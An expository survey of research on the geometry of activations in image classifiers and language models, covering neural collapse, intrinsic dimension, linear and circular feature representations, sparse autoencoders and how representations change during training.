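In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) looked for structure that remains after collapse. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet on the five merged labels. By the usual measures, its activations collapsed into five clusters in a simplex frame, but the two original classes still formed separate groups within each cluster.

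To measure how much of the original labelling they could recover, Yang and colleagues projected each merged class to two dimensions with t-SNE and split it into two clusters. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the ten resulting cluster labels from the full activations, and tested it on new images. Its accuracy on the ten original classes was over 93%, about what the same architecture achieves when trained on all ten labels.

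The test on new images is essential because t-SNE can produce clusters that aren't in the data. If the split inside each merged class had nothing to do with the original classes, about half of the labels would be wrong. The researchers did specify that each merged class had exactly two parts and which name for each part gave the best score.

A numerical example shows how such a small remaining variance can still distinguish the subclasses. Suppose one merged class lies near 10 on a line and another near −10. Within the first, airplanes lie around 10.05 and dogs around 9.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The variance within the merged class is 0.0026 and the variance between the two merged classes is 100, so the ratio is 0.000026 and the class looks like a single point. But the gap between airplanes and dogs is ten times the standard deviation of either group, so a boundary at 10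 separates them almost perfectly. How well the subclasses can be told apart depends on the gap between them relative to their own spread, not on the distance to the other merged class.

The subclusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the data. This doesn't contradict the theorem that full collapse is optimal, since training may approach the optimum very slowly. Yang and colleagues also proved a limited result about how the subclusters arise, for a network with one hidden layer and data from four well-separated Gaussian clusters that share two labels. Under certain conditions, gradient descent aligns the hidden units with the centres of the four clusters more than with the noise in individual examples, so points from the same cluster end up much closer together than points that only share a label.

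They also tried the reverse, randomly splitting each CIFAR-10 class into two labels. The network had to memorise which airplanes were "airplane 1" and which were "airplane 2". At the end of training, the two halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes, although nothing in the labels linked them.

### Which training choices preserve subclasses

Classes with little in common, such as airplanes and dogs, are easy to keep apart. When Yang and colleagues trained networks on the 20 natural groups of CIFAR-100, the subclasses separated much less clearly than when the same classes were grouped at random. In the natural groups, bicycles and motorcycles mixed with each other but stayed apart from buses and trains, and crabs mixed with lobsters.

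Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) studied this on larger photographs in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*. One of their datasets had 13 broad classes, each made up of four ImageNet classes. They trained networks on only the broad labels, clustered the activations of new images within each broad class, and scored how well the clusters matched the ImageNet subclasses, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Scores were low but above chance when the broad classes were natural groups. Shuffling the subclasses among the broad classes raised scores substantially in both VGG and ResNet.

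Because the shuffling changed only the grouping, this is good evidence that the grouping itself affects the geometry. Nguyen and Kornblith suggest this is because a network can predict a label that covers several kinds of dog from features common to all dogs, whereas for a label that covers dogs, buses and strawberries, it has to learn separate features for each and combine them.

Other choices mattered too:

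- Architecture: a vision transformer separated subclasses less well than a ResNet. Yang and colleagues found subclusters in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG.
- Loss: training on squared error instead of cross-entropy lowered the scores in the last few layers.
- Normalisation: adding normalisation steps to VGG moved the best layer earlier but did not raise the best score.

Repeated training runs gave similar scores but often grouped the images differently. A score therefore measures how well the clusters match human categories on average, but the particular clusters can depend on the run. Successful clustering also does not show that a network uses the subclasses. The airplane-and-dog network never had to distinguish airplanes from dogs, so the difference between them could be a by-product of learning to recognise both.

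### How clusters and dimension change with depth

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of the latent space at each layer of trained image classifiers. It rose in the early layers and then fell gradually towards the output. In every layer, it was orders of magnitude smaller than the number of units. Its value in the last hidden layer predicted accuracy on new images.

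Counting high-variance directions with principal component analysis did not reveal this pattern, which suggests that the activations lie on curved sets. Untrained networks and networks trained on random labels did not show the pattern. Zhu and colleagues found that large networks do collapse on random labels, so the fall in dimension seems more closely tied than collapse is to learning something that applies to new images.

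The early rise is less certain because it may come from the estimator. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) also attributes rises near the input to the measurement method. In its experiments on synthetic data built from nested parts, the estimate fell steadily from layer to layer without rising first.

In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), Doimo and colleagues tracked the density of ImageNet activations across a network's layers. They looked for density peaks, where activations are more crowded than in the surrounding space. Early layers had a single peak. Later layers had several, first for broad groups of classes with related meanings and then for narrower groups. Peaks for single classes appeared only close to the output, in a sharp transition that the researchers compare to the formation of droplets or crystals in a liquid.

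*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that in ResNet-152, a network with about 150 layers, two peaks still contained 97% of the images at layer 142. The transition took place between layers 142 and 153. This accurate classifier therefore had no separate cluster for each class through most of its depth.

Class information is already present in layers before the late transition. When Nguyen and Kornblith trained linear probes for the subclasses on successive layers of a ResNet, accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, while the clustering scores went up and down. Classes can be linearly separable in a layer without having gaps between them. These profiles describe networks after training, so they can't show why training produces the clusters only in the late layers, or whether accuracy would suffer if the clusters formed in earlier layers.

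Hui and colleagues offer a preliminary idea about the first of these questions. They suggest that once the last layer has collapsed, it stays nearly fixed and may cause the layer before it to collapse, and so on backwards through the network. They report one experiment on this, using a network with three hidden layers trained on 1,000 digits. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first hidden layer collapsed least. They don't claim that earlier layers would eventually collapse completely.

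### Variation towards rival classes

Many current image networks train without labels, and their classes don't collapse. In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) studied the variation that remains within classes in 36 trained networks for images, audio and text. They used a classifier that scales each class mean (centroid) to length 1 and picks the class whose scaled centroid has the largest inner product with the activation vector. For text, each class was a word, and the activations came from the position just before the word or from a blank in its place.

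The largest image network, DINOv3 7B, has 4,096 coordinates per vector. An image's deviation from its class mean was typically about 1.5 times as long as the mean. If these deviations pointed in random directions, they would cause almost no errors, because a random vector in 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to every class mean. However, the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet was 85.5%, an error rate of 14.5%.

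To find out why, Avidan and colleagues took the stored activations and rotated the deviations of each class at random around the class mean. This preserved the size and internal shape of every class and the distances between class means. It removed only the alignment between deviations and centroids, and accuracy rose to essentially 100%. The other networks behaved in the same way:

| Network | Task | Accuracy | After rotation | Rivals behind 90% of closest contests |
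|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 7B | 1,000 image classes | 85.5% | 100.0% | 14.4 |
| SSLAM | 310 sound classes | 62.8% | 99.9% | 11.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 320 missing words | 76.7% | 100.0% | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 320 next words | 54.0% | 100.0% | 33.7 |

Each example has a strongest competitor among the other classes. The last column gives the number of these rival classes needed, on average, to cover 90% of a class's examples. Most rivals make sense. Those for leopards include jaguars and cheetahs, and those for king crabs include plates, which often appear in the same photographs.

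A calculation with one rival shows how alignment produces errors. Let R be the typical length of a deviation relative to the class mean, and g the cosine between the two centroids. Let a² and b² be the shares of the deviations' variance that lie along the class's own centroid and along the rival's, and let ρ be the correlation between the two components. If these components are Gaussian, the image's own class beats the rival with probability

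Φ( (1 − g) / (R √(a² + b² − 2ρab)) ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. Values close to the averages for DINOv3 7B and its strongest rivals are R = 1.5, g = 0.3, a = 0.24, b = 0.12 and ρ = 0. They give Φ(1.74) = 0.96, so the class loses to this one rival about 4% of the time. With randomly oriented deviations, a and b would both be 1/64, and the class would lose only if the difference in scores fell 21 standard deviations below its average.

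The full theory combines the 20 strongest rivals of each class. Without correction, it overestimated accuracy in every network, because extreme deviations are more common than in a Gaussian distribution. Avidan and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying R by one fitted number per network. The predicted accuracies of individual classes then correlated with the measured ones at 0.951 for DINOv3 7B and 0.955 for Qwen3-32B, a language model, with typical errors of about 4 and 7 percentage points. One number per network can't account for differences among hundreds of classes, so most of this agreement comes from the geometry. But the theory's other inputs come from the same labelled activations whose accuracy it predicts, so it explains errors in terms of geometry rather than forecasting performance on new data.

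The rotation experiment uses a different rotation for each class, so it requires the correct label of every image and can't improve a real classifier. It also changes stored activations rather than a running network. It shows where the centroid classifier's errors come from, but not why training produced the alignment or whether the network itself uses these directions. Trained linear classifiers outperformed centroids by an average of 4.7 percentage points on images, 8.8 on audio and 12.1 on missing words, so centroids don't capture everything that a linear classifier can use.

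The comparison across model sizes is the most direct evidence on whether better networks have tighter clusters. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, accuracy at predicting the next word rose from 41% to 57%, and the average R rose from 1.98 to 2.20. The classes became slightly wider relative to their means, but a smaller share of their variation was in the direction of the strongest competing class.

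## Measurements of trained language models

In each layer, an image classifier produces one activation vector per labeled photograph, whereas a language model produces one for every token, and most tokens have no label. Researchers therefore measure the whole cloud of activations, look for regions in it, or examine how the model arranges a family of related words, such as the weekdays.

### Estimated dimension across layers

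Valeriani and colleagues measured an early peak in estimated intrinsic dimension in a protein model, and the peak also appeared in transformers trained on images. In both cases, activations from just after the peak were the most useful for tasks the networks were not trained on, such as recognising distantly related proteins.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in five language models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. All five have 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per vector. The inputs were 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of texts. For each passage, they used the activation vector of the last token, the only one that can depend on the whole passage.

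Cheng and colleagues used an estimator that generalises the two-nearest-neighbour method by comparing a point's distances to its k-th and 2k-th neighbours. To reduce the effect of noise, they varied k and chose a value where the estimate stayed stable.

The estimates were on the order of ten, far below 4,096. They peaked in all five models. In four of them, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak, usually smaller, appeared near the last layer.

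Untrained models had no peak. Shuffling the words of the texts, which preserves their frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning, kept the estimated dimension low in every layer. The peak therefore depends on both training and coherent text. Since Schulte and Rügamer's proof rules out a rise in the true dimension, the middle layers probably stretch differences between passages that were too small to affect the estimate in earlier layers.

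Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the model regroups the passages. For each passage, they found its nearest neighbour in one layer, A, and looked up that neighbour's rank in another layer, B, where rank 1 is the closest. Their measure is

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank,

where N is the number of passages. It is close to 0 if nearest neighbours stay close. With 10,000 passages, random ranks would average about 5,000 and give a value of 1. Passages that were neighbours at the peak were often far apart in the first layer, so the model had regrouped them by something other than the input's initial representation. The peak layers of different models predicted each other's neighbours well.

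Probes for grammar and meaning improved from poor to fair around the peak in dimensionality, as did classifiers for toxic comments and film-review sentiment. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models begin processing meaning in the layers around the peak. Earlier, preliminary evidence on language from Valeriani and colleagues had placed this processing in the low-dimensional layers after the peak. The two accounts can be partly reconciled if information about meaning first becomes usable at the peak and easier to use in later layers. Models with an earlier peak also predicted text better, but only five models were compared, so other differences between them could explain this.

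### Why cosines can mislead

Many studies of language models compare activations by cosine similarity, which depends on where the zero point is. In the cat and truck example, the cat at (2, 1) and the truck at (−2, −1) point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. If a layer adds (10, 10) to every activation, they move to (12, 11) and (8, 9) and their cosine becomes 0.995, although their positions relative to each other haven't changed. Subtracting the average activation restores the original cosine. Yao and colleagues note that cosines computed after this centring don't change when all the activations shift by the same vector.

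A cloud is anisotropic if its vectors point in some directions more than others. A common test is the average cosine between random pairs of activations, which is near zero for an isotropic cloud centred on zero. A high average can come from a shift like the one above, or from a few coordinates with extreme values, like those Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found.

A single extreme coordinate can dominate the cosine between two vectors. If two vectors have 1,000 coordinates and 999 of them are 1 or −1 at random, the cosine over those 999 is typically within a few hundredths of zero. If the last coordinate is 100 in both vectors, the full cosine is 10,000/10,999 on average, or about 0.91. Centring removes this effect if that coordinate is close to 100 for every input. If it is 100 for half of the inputs and −100 for the rest, centring leaves it unchanged, and the cosine is about 0.91 when the coordinate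 has the same sign in both vectors and about −0.91 when it doesn't. Dropping the coordinate or scaling it down would let the other 999 influence the cosine more, but the model may rely on that coordinate, so the adjusted cosines describe a modified space.

### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the vectors that represent tokens before the model takes context into account. On a d-dimensional manifold, the number of points within a small distance r of a token grows roughly as rᵈ, so plotting the logarithm of this number against the logarithm of r gives a roughly straight line with slope d.

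Suppose the points are spread over a lollipop shape, a thin stick attached to a solid ball. Around a point on the stick, the number of points within distance r first grows in proportion to r, so the slope is 1. The slope jumps once r is large enough to reach the ball. A lollipop is not a manifold because no single dimension fits the place where the stick meets the ball. A decrease in slope does not necessarily rule out a manifold. A long ribbon is a manifold, and its slope falls from 2 at distances smaller than its width to 1 at larger distances.

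Robinson and colleagues therefore used two kinds of test. The stricter test rejects the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changes significantly in either direction. The looser tests allow shapes like the ribbon, which they call fibre bundles, and reject only if the slope increases.

| Model | Tokens | Reject a manifold | Reject a fibre bundle (smaller / larger distances) |
|---|---|---|---|
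| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the strict test, but a manifold can't have even one irregular point. The threshold for rejection was a p-value of 0.001, so without correction for the number of tests, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections in each of the two larger vocabularies and 32 in each of the smaller ones, close to the counts in the table. Robinson and colleagues report that their p-values account for multiple testing. Even if they did not, multiplying each model's smallest p-value by its number of tokens would still give about 0.01 or less. The evidence that each vocabulary contains at least one irregularity is therefore stronger than the evidence for how many it contains.

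A rejection can also mean that the embeddings lie on a very curved manifold. The tests apply only at distances where curvature is negligible, and the researchers estimated that range by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. Passing the tests is not evidence of a manifold. Apart from the tests, the researchers found that the estimated dimension varied widely between tokens. At small distances in Mistral-7B, the estimate was 9 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 220 or more for another quarter.

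Many of the irregular tokens are word fragments or can only begin a word. Robinson and colleagues suggest that tokens may be irregular because they have several meanings or grammatical roles. "Monitor", for example, can be a noun or a verb. They predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable answers, but leave testing this to future work. They also prove that irregularities can carry through to the output of "generic" transformers under certain conditions, though a trained transformer need not be generic in this sense.

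### Local regions

Measures of the whole cloud can't show how its shape differs from place to place. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, approximated the cloud with many local Gaussians, each with its own centre and its own main directions of variation. In their model, an activation in region k is

h = μₖ + Wₖz + noise,

where μₖ is the centre, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions and z is a list of ten numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, each centre with its ten directions takes 45,056 numbers. A full covariance matrix for each region would take about 8.4 million.

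Researchers used two layers from each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, about a third and two thirds of the way through each model. For each layer, they fitted mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 Gaussians to 100 million activations from The Pile, a large collection of text. Fitting adjusted the Gaussians to lower the average surprisal of the activation vectors. A language model then labelled a sample of the Gaussians, and the researchers compared its labels with human annotators' labels.

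Some Gaussians were narrow and covered a single token or pattern, such as the word "National" in different contexts, while others were broad and covered a theme such as film genres. In Gemma, larger mixtures contained mostly narrow Gaussians, but in Llama most were broad even in the mixture of 32,000. Shafran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations cluster mainly by token and Llama's mainly by meaning. The two models differ in size, normalisation and the design of their attention layers, so the comparison can't show what causes the difference.

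Themes often spanned several Gaussians. Among 670 Gaussians from the mixtures of 8,000, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. One neighbourhood covered emotions, with separate Gaussians for happiness and surprise.

None of this shows that gaps separate the regions. A mixture of 8,000 Gaussians will divide any cloud of points into 8,000 parts, even a continuous one, and neighbouring points on a continuous surface would also share themes. A matched Gaussian cloud like Abrahao's would provide a baseline.

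### The linear representation hypothesis

Most research on how models represent single concepts starts from the linear representation hypothesis. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) divide it into the claim that all representations in a trained language model lie along one-dimensional lines and the claim that each activation vector is a sum of a few of these representations. If one direction represented French and another represented legal language, the activation for a French contract would contain some of each. As in the toy models of superposition, a model could have many more directions than coordinates if only a few directions were active at once.

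The first evidence for linear directions came from word embeddings. Pierucci and colleagues give the standard example, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Later, linear probes recovered the latitude and longitude of places, the truth of statements and the positions of pieces in the board game Othello. Arditi and colleagues found a direction in activation space linked to refusal. Removing it made models refuse far fewer requests, and adding it made them refuse more.

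The probe results are weak evidence that models represent concepts along straight lines, because a linear probe can also recover dates when years lie along a curve. The refusal experiment is better evidence because it changed the model's behaviour, but it tested only one concept, and the first claim is about all concepts.

Any two unrelated directions span a plane, so to find a counterexample, Engels and colleagues first had to define a truly two-dimensional feature. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation makes its coordinates either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible because they could vary independently. A circle is not reducible, because its coordinates depend on each other however it is rotated, and both are active at most points. On a circle of radius 1, for example, if the first coordinate is 1, the second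 must be 0, and if the first is 0, the second must be 1 or −1.

Real activations satisfy such definitions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues measured how closely each candidate met them. They found circles for days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and a circular arrangement of years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. They also intervened on the circles while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B solved problems that required adding days or months, and reported that the models use the circles to compute the answers.

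These results count against the first claim but not the second, because an activation can still be a sum of features if some of them are two-dimensional. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the broader sense that they lie in a subspace with few dimensions.

### A circle or seven points?

In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found that early times of day shifted the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as one would expect if the whole circle of weekdays represented time, including the points between days. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this idea, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, by looking for inputs whose activations fall between the days.

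The first test used sentences such as "It was 9 am on Monday", with 22 different times and all seven days. The direction with the most variance corresponded to the time, and the weekday circle lay in the plane of the next two directions. Of the variation between the average activations for different times, 99.8% lay outside that plane. The remaining 0.2% shifted activations towards neighbouring days by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size.

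A point between Monday and Tuesday may instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences that favoured one day over another to different degrees. The activations moved mainly along the spokes from the centre to each day, rather than along the arcs between days.

Researchers collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. The activations formed seven clusters, and the arcs between them were empty. The researchers also replaced the final weekday with each of the other six and found that changing the context moved all seven points together but did not rotate them. Small changes to an activation affected later layers less when the activation was near a weekday than when it was between two weekdays.

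Engels et al. and Gupta et al. agree that the days are in calendar order. Researchers interpolated the curve that joins them, and the model's activations rarely fall along it between one day and the next. Weekdays are an unfavourable case for a continuous curve, however, because each day has its own name and ordinary text seldom refers to anything between two days. The result doesn't settle whether there are also gaps between a model's representations of different values of a quantity such as distance or brightness.

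### Simplices, hierarchies and curves

Categories such as mammals, birds and fish have no natural order. According to Pierucci and colleagues, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park and colleagues, 2024) represents such concepts as polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides and corners. The simplest kind is a simplex, which would be a triangle for three kinds of animal and a tetrahedron for four. The paper describes the levels of a hierarchy as perpendicular directions, so the direction that separates mammals from birds is perpendicular to the one that represents animals in general.

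Whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the inner product used to measure angles. According to Yao and colleagues, Park and colleagues specify an inner product that makes the directions for two concepts perpendicular when the concepts can vary independently. Yao and colleagues also cite Golechha and colleagues, who object that nearly perpendicular directions are common in high dimensions anyway and that whitening can produce them.

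Whitening rescales a cloud of points so that its variance is the same in every direction, and this can create regular shapes by itself. It turns any triangle in a plane into an equilateral one. More generally, it turns any K points that span K − 1 dimensions into a regular simplex, whatever they represent. This exact result doesn't apply to a whole vocabulary, which usually has far more tokens than coordinates, but a claim about simplices or perpendicular hierarchies still needs a null baseline, such as random groups of words put through the same steps.

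Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) developed a theory of representation manifolds for ordered quantities. According to Gupta and colleagues, the theory relates the geometry of activations to the structure of the concept they represent. In one form of this relation, distance along a curve, rather than straight-line distance, matches distance between concepts.

The arch of years from the theory section illustrates the difference. With σ = 50, years that are 50, 100 and 200 years apart have straight-line distances of 1.12, 1.32 and 1.40, so these distances barely grow after the first century. Consecutive years are about 0.2 apart, so the same three intervals measured along the curve, one year at a time, have lengths of about 10, 20 and 40, in proportion to the time elapsed. The same is true of any curve on which consecutive years are equally far apart. Testing for this proportionality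 in a language model therefore tests whether the model spaces years evenly, and a model that placed years in the early centuries closer together than later ones would fail.

### How sparse autoencoders break up a curve

Engels and colleagues found the circles by starting with sparse autoencoders, which aren't designed to find circles. The earlier calculation for the months showed that the sparsity penalty favours twelve separate directions over four shared ones. Engels and colleagues make the same argument in general terms and use it to regroup the separate directions.

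One version of the method links every pair of dictionary directions whose cosine exceeds a threshold, then treats each connected group as one candidate feature. Suppose the autoencoder has learned twelve month directions, spaced 30 degrees apart around a circle, and the threshold is 0.7. January links to February, with a cosine of 0.87, February links to March, and so on round the year. All twelve end up in one group, although January and July have a cosine of −1. If the autoencoder had learned only four directions, 90 degrees apart, there would be no links and this version would miss the circle.

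Without this kind of grouping, a curve can be hard to recognise. In an example from Goodfire, words in a language model lie along a curve according to how well they rhyme with "-ore". "Door" is at one end, near-rhymes such as "car" are farther along, and poor rhymes such as "wire" are at the other end. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds this curve from 23 directions, but none of their automatically generated labels refers to rhyme. One direction is labelled as words beginning with "Hor", another as words related to absorption, and another as the names of parties in legal opinions.

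The labels may be part of the problem, since the method describes each direction separately. Goodfire also chose the example as an illustration and had not yet published the method it used to find the curve, so we can't tell from this example how often autoencoders break up curves this way.

Shafran and colleagues split 50 activations into parts with each of two methods, their local Gaussians and public sparse autoencoders, and measured how much of the parts' total length was interpretable. The average was 96% for the Gaussians and 29% for the autoencoders. However, the Gaussian method splits an activation into only two parts, a centre and a local offset, while an autoencoder uses many. Also, people judged whether the offset placed an activation among similar examples, while a language model judged whether each autoencoder direction's existing description fitted the context. The gap in scores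 therefore reflects the judging procedure as well as the geometry.

### Several hypotheses under one name

Even when a concept corresponds to a direction, "linear" can mean different things. Yao and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims. One is that adding the same vector always changes the same property. Another is that a linear probe can read the property, and a third is that activations are sums of dictionary directions. A further version allows a concept to occupy a subspace of several dimensions, and the weekday circle fits this version.

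The refusal experiments show how easy it is to confuse these claims. Arditi and colleagues added an arrow to the model's activations in one intervention, and in the other they removed whatever part of each activation pointed along that arrow. Both interventions worked. Doubling the arrow's length would double the change in the first but make no difference in the second, so the first result concerns an arrow with a particular length, while the second concerns only its direction. Yao and colleagues don't dispute either result, but they object to treating the two as evidence for a single claim.

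Some angles inside a transformer are arbitrary. In attention, the step that moves information between tokens, each token has a query vector and a key vector, and queries and keys affect the result only through their inner products. If we double the first coordinate of every query and halve the first coordinate of every key, these inner products stay the same. But the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), with a cosine of −0.6. Angles between keys therefore depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights training happened to produce. Rescaling queries and keys this way does not affect the residual stream, so it is no reason to distrust angles there.

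Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one particular set of weights is a fact about the model people use. They argue that a more general claim requires evidence that the same geometry recurs across training runs, and that researchers rarely provide it.

### Directions linked to words the model could say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), Anthropic studied which parts of an activation a model can put into words, mainly in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. The title refers to a theory in neuroscience that the brain makes a small share of its information available to many processes at once.

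For each layer, a matrix J describes how a small change in an activation affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. Multiplying J by the unembedding matrix gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "soccer" raises that word's score at the same position or a later one, on average across contexts.

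There are more tokens than coordinates, so unrestricted sums of these directions could reach every point in the space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of sums that use only a few of the directions, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients. This set is a collection of many overlapping cones, not a subspace in the usual sense. For example, if a plane had three such directions, 120 degrees apart, and each point could use only one, the J-space would be three rays from the origin, and the midpoint between points on two different rays would lie outside it.

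The J-space part of an activation accounted for at most 10% of the variance in any layer. To test whether this part affects the model's answers, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They estimated a vector for each item, split it into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped one part at a time for another item's while the model ran. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size.

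Variance was a poor guide to importance, as it was for the ten highest-variance directions of Pythia-1B. Some of the J-space's advantage is built in, because Gurnee and colleagues chose its directions for their effect on output words. They found that its contents also tracked intermediate steps the model did not write down. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the direction for "nine" became prominent in the middle layers, followed by the one for "seven". The basic method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switch to the next word of the output.

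## Measurements repeated during training

Researchers apply the same measure to the same inputs at successive checkpoints to find out when a network's internal arrangement appeared, which a measurement of the finished network can't show. These repeated measurements show the order of events but not their causes, because many things change together during training. The weights grow, the learning rate follows its schedule and the model processes more text. Two quantities that each drift in one direction will correlate even if neither affects the other.

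Developers do not publish checkpoints of frontier models, the most capable systems. Most of the evidence on language models therefore comes from two public families: Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the institute AI2.

Even public checkpoints need to be verified. Abrahao tried to load eight checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B, but the software silently returned the final model every time. The error became apparent because the measurements did not change from one checkpoint to the next.

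### Contraction, expansion and compression

Li and colleagues tracked Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion during training. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 passages of web text through the model and computed the effective rank of the final-layer activations for each passage's last token.

The effective rank went through three phases while the loss fell almost steadily. It dropped early in training, while the learning rate was still rising to its full value. It then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again as the leading directions took a larger share of the variance. The middle layers went through the same three phases. The representations of the larger OLMo-2 model, which trained on about 4 trillion tokens, expanded and compressed further late in training, so a longer run may have more than three phases.

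To relate the phases to what the models were learning, Li and colleagues compared the models with a simple lookup method. The method finds the longest ending of a given text that also occurs in the training data, then predicts the next token from what followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the matching ending was five tokens or shorter in 89% of cases. A model whose probabilities rank answers in the same order as the lookup method has therefore learned mostly short-range word statistics.

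In the Pythia models, this agreement rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA, by contrast, rose mostly during the compression. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short phrases while their activations expand, and learn to use longer stretches of context while they compress. The timing is consistent with this, but TriviaQA also requires knowing facts, so the higher accuracy could also come from better factual knowledge.

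On SciQ, the multiple-choice science test from the section on measurement, accuracy rose during both the expansion and the compression, so it didn't depend on the effective rank moving in a particular direction. Accuracy and effective rank were still negatively correlated over whole training runs (−0.62 to −0.89), but such a correlation can result from accuracy rising throughout while the rank falls for much of the run.

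The compression also increases the variance of directions that the science test hardly needs. Pythia-1B did as well without its ten highest-variance directions as with them, and no better than guessing with only those ten (see the section on measurement). The same held for five other models, where removing the ten directions changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points and keeping only those ten left it between 15.5% and 23.2%. So the growing variance of these directions probably doesn't explain the better answers.

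### A small model with the same phases

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a toy model that they could analyse. A linear map turns each input into a feature vector with fewer coordinates than there are classes, and a weight matrix turns that vector into a score for each class. Some classes are much more common than others, as with tokens in text.

Training on cross-entropy first separates the common classes. The features then spread out and the effective rank rises as predictions for those classes become more confident. Finally, the rare classes begin to separate. There are too few dimensions for each class to have its own, so the model reuses existing directions, mainly the dominant one, and the effective rank falls.

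The analysis describes how the size σᵢ of each direction grows. (Its square is proportional to the variance along that direction.) The rate of growth is

dσᵢ/dt = η gᵢ σᵢ,

where η is the learning rate and gᵢ measures the prediction errors that remain along that direction. Large directions therefore grow faster, but this alone doesn't cause compression. If two directions have sizes 2 and 1 and the same g, they can grow to 4 and 2, which leaves their shares of the variance at 80% and 20%. The effective rank falls only if g is also larger for the leading direction. In the simulation, the leading direction pulled ahead after about 200 steps.

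The compression disappeared when all classes were equally common, when the features had three coordinates for four classes (just enough for a simplex frame), or when squared error replaced cross-entropy. In each case, the effective rank rose and did not fall again.

These experiments show that unequal frequencies and too few dimensions can produce the phases under cross-entropy. Language models meet both conditions, but the analysis assumes a linear network and inputs so distinct that learning about one never affects another. It leaves open whether the same mechanism operates in a transformer.

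### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After training on general text, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions. Li and colleagues measured this process in Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model that AI2 built from Llama-3.1-8B in three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other.
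- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

The effective rank rose throughout the first two stages and fell throughout the third.

For DPO, Li and colleagues point to a similarity with contrastive learning. If r measures how much more probable an answer has become since the start of this stage, the loss for one pair is

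−ln [ exp(r₊) / (exp(r₊) + exp(r₋)) ],

where r₊ belongs to the preferred answer and r₋ to the rejected one. This has the form of the contrastive loss from the theory section, with a single competitor. However, contrastive learning compares activation vectors directly, while DPO compares the probabilities of whole answers. The theorem that contrastive learning favours an even spread therefore doesn't carry over to DPO.

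The compression under RLVR came with less varied problem-solving. On a set of competition mathematics problems, 2,400 steps of RLVR made the model more likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts, but less likely to do so in 256.

A made-up case shows how both can happen. Suppose one model solves the first of two problems 90% of the time and never solves the second, while another solves each problem 2% of the time. With 16 attempts per problem, the first model solves about half of the problems on average and the second about 28%. With 256 attempts, the first still solves half, but the second solves over 99%. Training can therefore make a model more reliable on some problems while reducing the number it can solve at all.

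These results come from one sequence of models. Each stage used different data and started from the model the previous stage produced, so the effect of a training method is hard to separate from the effects of its data and its place in the sequence. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

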